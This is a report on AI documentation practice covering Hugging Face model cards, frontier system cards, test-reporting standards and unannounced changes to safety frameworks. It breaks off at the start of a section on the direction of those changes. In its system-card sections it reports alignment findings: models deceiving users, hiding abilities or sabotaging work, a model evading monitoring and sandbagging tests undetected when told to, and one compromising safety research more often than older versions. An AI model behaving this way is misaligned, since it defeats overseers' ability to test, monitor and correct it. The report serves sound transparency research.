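Few cards on Hugging Face mention the EU's AI Act so far. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and Spaces a month after the EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Only 2,000 cards matched their search terms, and many of the matches were false. The cards that do mention the Act mostly state who is responsible for complying, rather than how the developer complies. However, the Act's duties on general-purpose models don't apply to many of the small, specialised models on the site.

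### What the cards contain

Liang and colleagues used software to search all 32,111 cards for keywords associated with each section of the template. For example, a mention of CO2 counted as an environmental impact section. The first column of percentages below is calculated from their figures, assuming that a model without a card documents nothing.

| Section | Share of all models | Share of cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded cards |
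|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 31.8% | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 7.5% | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 6.6% | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 6.2% | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 0.9% | 2.0% | 9% |

All three columns describe the same site on the same day, but the share that discusses limitations depends on the total used. It is 7.5% of all models, 17.4% of all model cards and 39% of the most popular cards.

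The choice of total can even reverse a trend, because disclosure can rise as a share of all models while it falls as a share of cards. Suppose a site has 100 models, 40 of them have cards, and 10 of those cards discuss limitations. That is 10% of models and 25% of cards. If software then writes cards for another 30 models, and 3 of the new cards discuss limitations, the share rises to 13% of models but falls to 19% of cards (13 of 70). Liang and colleagues reported that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week. Many new cards with little content could produce such a fall even if no developer had become less open.

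Many cards also have headings with nothing under them. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues drew a random sample of 378 cards and sorted their sections by hand, checking whether the text under each heading matched it. They found a heading for intended use in 52.4% of the cards, but 31% of all cards had the heading with nothing under it, so only about 21% had any text there. Only one card had a section on ethical considerations.

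Bhat and colleagues got a similar result on ethics from their yes-or-no questions. Of the 132 sets of documentation they studied, 50 were Hugging Face cards for models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, and only one of those 50 discussed ethics or bias. On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as GitHub README files that never mentioned model cards, so labelling a README a model card seems to have made very little difference by itself.

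The gaps can make a model hard to use. Kadasi and colleagues examined sentiment analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. For 23% of the models, they couldn't tell from the documentation which output label meant which sentiment.

#### Training data

The studies agree much better about training data than about most other subjects:

| Study | Collected | Counted among | Share with information on training data |
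|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 378 cards | About 28% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards | About 24% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | August 2024 | 500 models | About 32% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models | 39% |

Liang and colleagues' figure is lower than their 74.3% for training sections because only about a third of those sections described the data. Many listed only technical settings, such as the number of passes through the data.

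The last row comes from *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, in which Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool that compiles a machine-readable record of what went into a model. They ran it on every model with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of those on the site. Because this leaves out the least-used models, their 39% doesn't show that practice has improved since 2022. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 159,000 models, which found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets. Licences show the same pattern, as the earlier study found one for 32% of models and Erfan and colleagues found one for 73%.

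The tool used by Erfan and colleagues also gives each record a completeness score out of 100. The average was 54.3, and even the lowest was 46.6, partly because 20 of the points are for details that the tool supplies itself, such as the record's own version number. The average record had 19.5% of the fields that depend on the model card, such as limitations and ethical considerations. All 97,940 records contained a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than a placeholder. That number is so low that it probably reflects how the tool extracts text as well as what developers wrote.

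### Out-of-scope use

The studies differ most on out-of-scope use. Kadasi and colleagues found no information about it for 99% of their 500 models, while Mamirov and colleagues found it in roughly 60% of the 100 Hugging Face cards they examined. The studies also differed in whether they counted models or cards, how strict they were, and which models they chose, and these differences could explain the gap.

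Counting models instead of cards makes very little difference for out-of-scope use. Of the 500 models, 99% had no information on it, which leaves only about five that did. Even if only 200 of the 500 had a card, those five would be 2.5% of cards.

The coding rules explain more of the difference, though probably not most of it. In Kadasi and colleagues' study, four people judged whether the information for each of the 39 items was full, partial or missing, and the majority view was used. They made nearly 80,000 judgements in all. Information in the wrong section or in a linked paper still counted as partial, which is fairly generous, so misplaced text can't explain the 99%. Mamirov and colleagues were probably more generous still, because their 60% includes cards with only a superficial remark. A card that stated "not for production use" might well have counted. They don't explain who or what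 graded the 100 cards.

The choice of models probably matters most. Kadasi and colleagues took the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 sentiment models, but the top 100 account for more than 99.99% of the downloads, so hardly anyone uses the other 400. Mamirov and colleagues state only that their 100 cards covered diverse types and sizes of model. Those cards were unusually good. Over 90% reported evaluation metrics, whereas even among the 100 most downloaded models, Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in only 47% of cards. Practice may have improved between 2022 and 2025, but it is unlikely to have improved that much.

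The choice of cards alone can greatly change the result. In Liang and colleagues' data, warnings about misuse appeared in 8.1% of all sections on uses, but in 44.6% of those in the 100 most downloaded cards. Bhat and colleagues report a figure between these two, 32%, for a collection that mixed Hugging Face cards with generally fuller ones from companies and GitHub.

The 99% figure is therefore much closer to the truth than the 60% figure for a model picked at random from the site. For a well-known model from a large developer, a reader has perhaps an even chance of finding at least a sentence on the subject.

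Automatic counts can miss information because model cards name their sections in many ways. The 100 cards that Mamirov and colleagues examined used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, and a keyword search is bound to miss some of these. Liang and colleagues assigned about 90% of the sections they found to a category. They also removed tables before analysing the text, so they could have missed test results that appeared only in a table.

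### Popular models

Nearly every study found that popular models are better documented. Kadasi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between a model's rank by downloads and the share of items with full information. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models on 31 features of the models and their pages, using 66,909 models collected in February 2026. The most consistent differences were in documentation, even without the most downloaded 1% of models. Bhat and colleagues are an exception, as they found no significant difference between the cards of the most popular models and those of less popular ones.

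Bhat and colleagues' results conflict with Liang and colleagues' mostly because the two studies covered different ranges of models and different numbers of cards. Bhat and colleagues compared 20 cards from the top 100 models with 30 from models ranked 101 to 370, so their "less popular" models were still among the most used on the site. With groups this small, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 40 percentage points or more on a single question. Liang and colleagues found limitations sections in 39% of the top 100 cards and 22% of the top 1,000, a real difference that a sample of 50 would probably miss.

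The popular cards that *Learning From the Best* reviewed manually were long and usually contained example code and links to a paper. The extra content in popular cards is therefore not always about risk. The study did not measure sections on limitations or intended use.

A fuller card is also only a weak sign that the model works well. Kadasi and colleagues tested the 500 models and found that full documentation had a correlation of at most 0.23 with performance. They also say that 88% of developers who reported a score overstated their model's performance, which is too harsh because most cards didn't specify the test data and Kadasi and colleagues used standard datasets of their own. A model can score 90% on one set of reviews and 70% on another, so a card that reports 90% may be honest. Still, the result shows that users shouldn't expect a model to match the score on its card when they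 run it on their own data.

### Adding cards to 42 models

Popular models might have better cards because good cards attract users, or because developers put more work into documenting models that many people use. Liang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with an experiment. They picked 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, each with no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

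The team added cards to 26 models in the week of 7 November 2022 and to the other 16 a week later, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. It also tracked 92 similar models whose cards it did not change, because downloads across the whole site rise and fall together. It estimated the effect using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison models from the change in the models with new cards.

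The two batches gave very different results:

| Batch | Change in downloads with a new card | 95% confidence interval | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 models | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% | +2.4% |
| 16 models | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% | No significant change |

In the larger batch, the new cards made no difference to downloads. Averaged over all 42 models, downloads rose by about 12%, but nearly nine-tenths of the increase came from the 16 models in the smaller batch. With so few models, a handful that happened to become popular that month could have produced the whole effect.

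Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden the effect in the first batch. This isn't convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were included to account for such events.

The design is still better than a simple correlation, because the researchers decided when the cards appeared. At best, it can show that replacing little or no documentation with a good card increases downloads over three weeks. It can't show which part of the card mattered, because the team tested only detailed cards. A card with clear installation steps might have worked as well as one with a thorough account of the model's biases. Downloads also don't measure whether people used the models more safely. A good warning should even reduce downloads, because people would skip models that don't suit their purpose.

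### Cards that software writes

Software already wrote parts of many cards in 2022. Of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 came from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model for the user and record the emissions. The other 97 appeared in only 0.3% of the 32,111 cards. The automatic sections are useful because they report a measurement of the particular model that readers would not otherwise have.

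Newer tools use language models to write the whole card. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first searches the model's research paper and Hugging Face page for information on each field, rephrasing its questions until it finds nothing new. It then fills any empty fields using unusually complete cards from similar models. It doesn't copy details such as the developer's name from those cards, but it treats intended use and limitations as properties that similar models share.

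In one example, a card for a coding model called OpenHands LM, the software took both the licence and the entry on out-of-scope use from other cards. Both entries may well be correct, but each developer chooses its own model's licence, and a deployer who relied on a wrong one could end up in court. Copying limitations is also risky, because people read them to learn how this particular model fails, and similar models may fail differently.

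Borrowed text undermines completeness as a measure. A limitations section written by a developer is at least weak evidence that somebody thought about the model's limits, but software can raise the completeness score by the same amount by filling the field from another card, which gives readers no new information about the model. Zhang and colleagues also built a completeness index and applied it to 123,013 cards for models with linked papers. Safety and ethics fields contributed almost nothing to the scores. Developers leave these fields empty most often, so most of the borrowed text would go there. The system draws only on the most complete 10% of cards that are also popular, so generated cards could eventually qualify as sources, and the system could then copy their guesses into other cards.

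Language models may not detect the problem when they grade model cards. Two models rated the generated cards slightly above cards that human annotators had prepared, but two groups of human evaluators preferred the human cards, by 3.98 to 3.74 and 3.50 to 3.32 on a five-point scale. One of the two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had also written the generated cards.

In *MetaGAI*, the same research group (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complete cards are also better. They gave ten language models the research paper for each of a large set of AI models and datasets, and had them write the documentation. They compared the results with reference cards based on the paper, the code and the Hugging Face page together. On model cards, GPT-5 Mini filled only 22% of the fields in the reference cards, but its text scored 4.28 out of 5 for quality. Gemma 3 27B filled 73%, but its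 text scored lower, at 3.94.

Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which language models that are more faithful to their sources leave more fields empty, but their results support this only weakly. The most faithful model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also filled the most fields, at 79%. The language models they tested are small or date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But no language model can extract information that the sources don't contain, and the ethics fields were among the hardest to fill because papers had so little on the subject. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check.

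Bhat and colleagues took the opposite approach with DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code and shows which are still empty, but the data scientist writes the text. In a test with 16 participants, those who had the tool gave more thought to ethical issues. Writing a card this way is slower than generating one, but a filled section still means that someone considered its topic.

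Researchers could keep completeness scores meaningful by counting text taken from other model cards separately. The AdaQE-CG system labels every entry it takes from another card, which makes this possible as long as developers keep the labels when they publish.

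## Have system cards become more detailed?

Since 2023, system cards have become more detailed about safety tests and slightly less detailed about how developers build their models. Anthropic's cards are several times as long as they were in early 2025, but OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is probably about as long as the one for GPT-4. The clearest cases of late or missing cards date from 2025, before a California law began requiring large developers to publish by the day of release.

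### Length

Nobody seems to have published a full series of page counts, but several people have counted individual cards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, records the pages of each card that describe each test. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) has July and November versions, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) adds newer models. Where the table says "at least", the number is the last page the institute cites from that document.

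| Company | Model | Date of card | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 60 pages |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 31.5 pages |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 28,000 words |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Just over 40 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | May 2025 | 122 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 pages |
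| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mid-2025 version | 17 pages |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | At least 8 pages, plus at least 15 in a report on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 4 | April 2025 | 14.5 pages |
| Meta | Muse Spark | First half of 2026 | At least 70 pages |
| xAI | Grok 3 | – | No card |
| xAI | Grok 4 | August 2025 | At least 6 pages |

Anthropic's system cards first became much longer with Claude 4. The software developer Willison (2025) noted in *System Card* that its card was nearly three times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) compares six pages for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 with more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview, but this overstates the growth because the six-page document was an addendum to the Claude 3 card, which was about 40 pages long. Anthropic's main cards therefore barely grew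 in the year before Claude 4, then became more than seven times as long by June 2026.

OpenAI's cards have not grown in the same way. The GPT-6 Astra card has 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards* site. At 400 to 500 words a page, it would fill 56 to 70 pages, about as long as the GPT-4 card. The newsletter writers behind the site, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), collected 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Astra's is the longest OpenAI card in their collection, so all the OpenAI cards in it are below that average, and Anthropic's cards pull the average up.

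Google splits its documentation between a short card and separate reports, so the length of the card alone understates how much Google publishes. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Future of Life Institute took most of its information about severe risks from a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro.

### What the extra pages cover

The next table uses the institute's page references to count the pages on tests of dangerous capabilities in three areas: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Each page counts once, and pages in companion reports count too.

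| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 33 (Claude Opus 4) | 38 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 34 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | 17 (o3) | 21 (GPT-5) | 17 (GPT-5.5) |
| Google | 8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 15 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 10 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Meta | 1 (Llama 4) | 1 (Llama 4) | 56 (Muse Spark) |
| xAI | 0 (Grok 3) | 2 (Grok 4) | 2 (Grok 4.1) |

Only Meta's count rose sharply. Anthropic's whole card grew by 110 pages between Claude 4 and Opus 4.7, but the pages on these three subjects increased by just one. Opus 4.7 is a slightly unfair choice, because Anthropic had already tested a more capable model, Mythos Preview, and could infer from those results that some dangers were lower for Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 was more capable still, so Anthropic (2026) could no longer rely on this inference and directly tested the model's ability to automate AI research.

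Much of the growth in Anthropic's system cards is in alignment tests, which look for behaviour the developer didn't intend, such as deceiving users, hiding abilities or sabotaging work. The Claude 4 card had 29 pages on these tests, which the Future of Life Institute calls the industry's first comprehensive alignment assessment. The institute cites 65 pages for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released four months later, including attempts to determine from the model's internal workings whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. OpenAI's coverage grew from two pages for o3, both on tests by the outside group Apollo Research, to six for GPT-5 and nine for GPT-5.5. Google's grew from two pages for Gemini 2.5 Pro to four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of which are in the report on Gemini 3 Pro.

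The newer alignment sections contain some unflattering results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), and when testers told it to underperform on tests without being caught, it succeeded. But when OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

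Meta's increase is also real. In the Llama 4 card, Meta stated that it had tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, but gave no results and hardly any method. For Muse Spark it describes the tests, compares the results with those of other models, and gives a risk level for each area. It discloses that the model without safeguards reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower once the safeguards were in place. (The 56 pages include alignment tests, which Meta doesn't separate from tests of AI research ability. For the other companies, the table leaves alignment tests out.)

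xAI's cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 were very short and had nothing on automating AI research. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

Page counts can hide changes within a section. For biological and chemical risks, the institute lists four tests across four pages in the o3 card and nine items across eight pages in the GPT-5.5 card. The nine include outside evaluations and a reward scheme for finding ways around the safeguards. For AI self-improvement, the number of tests fell from five to four and the number of pages from seven to four. None of the five o3 tests appears among the four for GPT-5.5, so readers can't compare self-improvement scores between the two cards. OpenAI has a good reason to drop tests that every new model passes, but the change makes it harder to see how quickly the models are improving.

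Outsiders were already testing models at the time of GPT-4. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers, and the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. In mid-2025, outside evaluations took up about five pages of the o3 card, two of the Claude 4 card and half a page of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Newer cards name more evaluators. Those in the GPT-5.5 card include SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research and the US and British governments' AI testing institutes. But Anthropic says in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it ran most of the evaluations itself.

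System cards have become less detailed on some safety subjects and more detailed on others. For GPT-4, OpenAI explained how it enforces its usage policy, but Wan and colleagues found that the o3 card barely touched on this. About half of the o3 card covered the most severe risks.

### Training data, size and compute

Developers' system cards now contain less information about training data than they did in 2025, though they never contained much. Anthropic's Claude 4 card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, listed five kinds of source: the public internet up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and data Anthropic generated itself. Willison called this description vague.

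The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than twice as long, but its equivalent passage is even vaguer. Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The passage no longer gives a cut-off date or mentions users' data, and readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic stopped training on users' conversations or just stopped mentioning them. The information about contractors has moved to a separate passage on crowd workers.

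Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a comparison with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that Anthropic also stopped disclosing some details about train-test overlap, but still disclosed more on this subject than OpenAI or Google.

OpenAI has made a similar cut. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, it named three broad sources of training data: the public internet, partners, and users and human trainers. In the 28,000-word Astra card, it wrote one sentence on the subject, stating only that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. But OpenAI gave more detail in its summary of Astra's training data for the EU, so overall it published more about Astra's data than about GPT-5's, although the system cards alone suggest the opposite.

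OpenAI had already withheld GPT-4's size and training compute in 2023, so newer cards can hardly disclose less about either. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic disclosed little about Fable 5's parameters, architecture, data or training methods, despite the length of its card.

Not every developer follows this pattern. Mamirov and colleagues found detailed sections on training data, architecture and sustainability in Google's documentation for Gemini 3. Meta gave the chip-hours and emissions from training in its Llama 4 card, but devoted only about a page to the most severe risks. In 2025, Meta disclosed more than OpenAI or Anthropic about how it built its model, but far less about whether the model was dangerous.

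The evidence is therefore much stronger for the growth in safety testing than for the decline in disclosure about how developers build models. Most of that information was missing from the leading developers' cards before the rapid growth began, so the new safety sections can't have replaced it. The two trends probably have different causes. Before releasing a dangerous model, developers need evidence that they tested it, while details of training data and compute mainly help competitors and people who might sue.

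### Late, short and missing cards

Several prominent models came out in 2025 without adequate documentation:

| Model | Released | What the company published |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | No card, and no safety results in the announcement |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | A short card about three weeks later, and a full technical report after that |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | A card at release, with no results for severe risks, and no technical report |
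| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | A short card dated 20 August, 42 days later |

Google said that its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google later called the model a preview and promised one detailed technical report per family of models, after general release. It's reasonable to hold back a final report while a model is changing. But the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, so calling it experimental or a preview didn't reduce the risks. Google could have published early results with a warning that they might change.

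OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card of its own because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. *Canonical Provider Documentation*, a list by the software vendor Ask Sage, marks the two smaller versions as having "no formal card" too. OpenAI did publish a card for its more capable o3 two days after releasing GPT-4.1, so it wasn't avoiding documentation altogether. Its argument is a good reason to skip some tests for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't justify publishing no card, because deployers who build products on GPT-4.1 need to know its ordinary weaknesses, such as how often it produces harmful content.

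xAI does not seem to have explained the delay for Grok 4. It dated its card for Grok 4.1 to the day it released the model in November 2025. The card was on time but very thin.

Delays in publishing system cards are hard to measure when a company releases a model in stages. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #77* that selected partners had already used it in a preview that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit. A card published on 9 July would be on time for the public but late for the partners. Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview without making the model generally available. *Overview*, an online guide to the 244-page card, describes it as Anthropic's first for a model without general release.

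California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The main 2026 cards appear to have been published on time. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Anthropic published that card on the day of release, and OpenAI did the same for Astra. This is weak evidence that the law works, because both companies usually published on time before it took effect. Even xAI, which has the worst record, published its Grok 4.1 card on time before the law took effect.

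Disputes have since shifted from whether a card exists to whether it contains everything it should. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for Astra, including one on the danger of losing control of the model. The allegation doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law. The Astra card has plenty of evidence on loss of control, such as monitoring results. The disagreement is presumably over whether test results count as a risk assessment, which would also need a judgement about how likely serious harm is and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

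#### Updates to existing models

Documentation is often thinner for updates than for major releases. Tech Brew (2025) reports on a study in which Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, compared seven models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 21 measures of transparency. It found that as companies released models more gradually, they documented each update less well, which the group called "documentation drift". David Robusto, who wrote the study, said that full documentation takes a lot of time and that companies struggle to document models as fast as they release them.

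Model releases have since become more frequent. Free Systems lists seven Anthropic models released between April and September 2026. Companies keep up partly by referring to earlier documents. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely the same as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI later covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card.

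This saves repetition, but it distorts comparisons of length. The length of the GPT-5.2 card understates how much information is available about the model, while the Astra card includes material on other models. Readers also have to work out which of the old results still apply, because a test of the predecessor may be a poor guide if the update has changed the model's behaviour.

### What length shows

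A long card is good evidence that the developer ran and reported many tests, since it would be hard to write 65 pages on alignment without doing substantial work. But length doesn't show whether the tests were good, whether the results are accurate, or whether the developer left out something important. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight documents, from GPT-4's to Muse Spark's, and argues that the evidence most critical to release decisions may still be inside the company.

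At 240 words a minute, the average system card in the Free Systems collection takes about two hours to read, and the whole collection of 476,000 words takes 33 hours. Reading all of it still wouldn't make the models easy to compare, because developers choose different tests and run even the same test under different conditions. A safety researcher may want every page, but a small business choosing a model would probably find two pages on what the model does badly more useful.

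Important results can also be easy to miss. The Simula analysis argues that Anthropic reports some of Mythos 5's safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Its most serious example is a British government test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. The card's executive summary doesn't mention this result, and describes the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Simula's criticism is less fair on self-harm, because Anthropic acknowledges in the same summary that the model's responses on that subject had got worse.

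Even the main conclusion of a 319-page document can be unclear. Anthropic describes the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" in the executive summary of its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but concludes in the body that the risk "remains very low". Three months later, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Someone who had read only the June summary would have seen no change, because that summary already said "low".

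## Are published safety claims accurate, checkable and kept up to date?

Outsiders can check few published safety claims, because developers leave out much of the information needed to do so. Reviewers who saw Anthropic's unpublished evidence agreed that the risks were low in August 2026, but found the support for this weaker than the published material suggested. Developers also revise the promises in their safety frameworks, and their own summaries clearly identify only about a third of the changes.

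### Interpreting a reported test

Suppose that Northfield, the invented developer from earlier, reports that its model scored 58% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It concludes that the model couldn't help a novice make a biological weapon. Readers need at least five more details to judge that conclusion:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The task | If the questions only ask for textbook facts, the score reveals little about practical laboratory work. |
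| How Northfield ran the model | A model that refuses a third of the questions can score badly and still know the answers. |
| A human baseline | 58% is alarming if experts average 40%, and less so if they average 80%. |
| Uncertainty | If the test has 33 questions and the model got 19 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 73%. |
| The threshold for concern | A limit of 60% means much more if Northfield set it before seeing the score. |

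The score is below the 60% limit, but the interval extends well above it, so 33 questions are too few to rule out the danger.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns questions like these into a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation (how testers get the model to perform at its best), results, baselines and interpretation. A report earns 0, 0.5 or 1 point on each criterion. To earn half a point on thresholds, for example, a developer must state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To earn the full point, it must also give the range of scores that would count as such evidence, justify that range, and disclose whether it was chosen before the test was run.

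Some details could help an attacker. A developer can leave these out of the public document and still get credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that vouches for them.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a thorough account of a badly designed test could earn full marks, though it would give readers enough information to notice the bad design.

### How well developers describe their tests

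In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the documents for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded the reporting separately, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. The number of STREAM's criteria that apply varies by test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.

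| Model | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

These were among the most detailed documents at the time, so other developers' reporting was presumably worse. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one of the three companies, which suggests that each could improve a good deal by copying the others. But no company gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or specified what result would prove its conclusion wrong.

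Missing details can change what a result appears to show. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creator, SecureBio, required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had probably hidden a real improvement. OpenAI could hardly have warned readers about this, because SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 card came out.

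Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the other three. The virology comparison favours Gemini because the human experts took the harder version of the test. Even so, readers of Google's document would not have learned that Gemini was close to expert level. Google did report uncertainty better than the other two developers, which gave no confidence intervals for their virology results.

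The documents predate STREAM, so these grades don't show how good current system cards are. STREAM requires the information to be in a single document, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the test.

The gaps extend beyond weapons to social impacts such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release documents from developers and 183 sources of evaluations made after release. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics and non-profits covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers have reliable information on subjects such as data sources, training costs and content moderation.

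### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

To rely on a published safety commitment, readers need to know whether it still applies. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers change the commitments in their safety frameworks without identifying the change.

Zhu collected the public versions of frameworks from 12 developers, seven of whom had issued more than one version. For 12 revisions, Zhu matched each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and looked for added commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, or if it changed who must act or what the developer will disclose. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not.

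Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. There are three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta changed its response to a "high" risk result from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its changelog states this.
- **Partly announced.** Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the figure and announced only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
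- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside research and government access. Only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remains, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentions the change.

The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not. Over the eight revisions for which the developer published an account, the rates are:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

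lenient rate = silent / all material changes = 118 / 392 = 30%

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
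| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |

xAI made the other four revisions, which contain 88 material changes, and published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves these changes out of the rates. Counting them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

The rates also leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu checked one of these revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted or only partly announced two of them. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

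Developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such files, most with trivial edits. But in March 2025 Meta removed the words "match or" from its framework's statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones.

#### The direction of the changes

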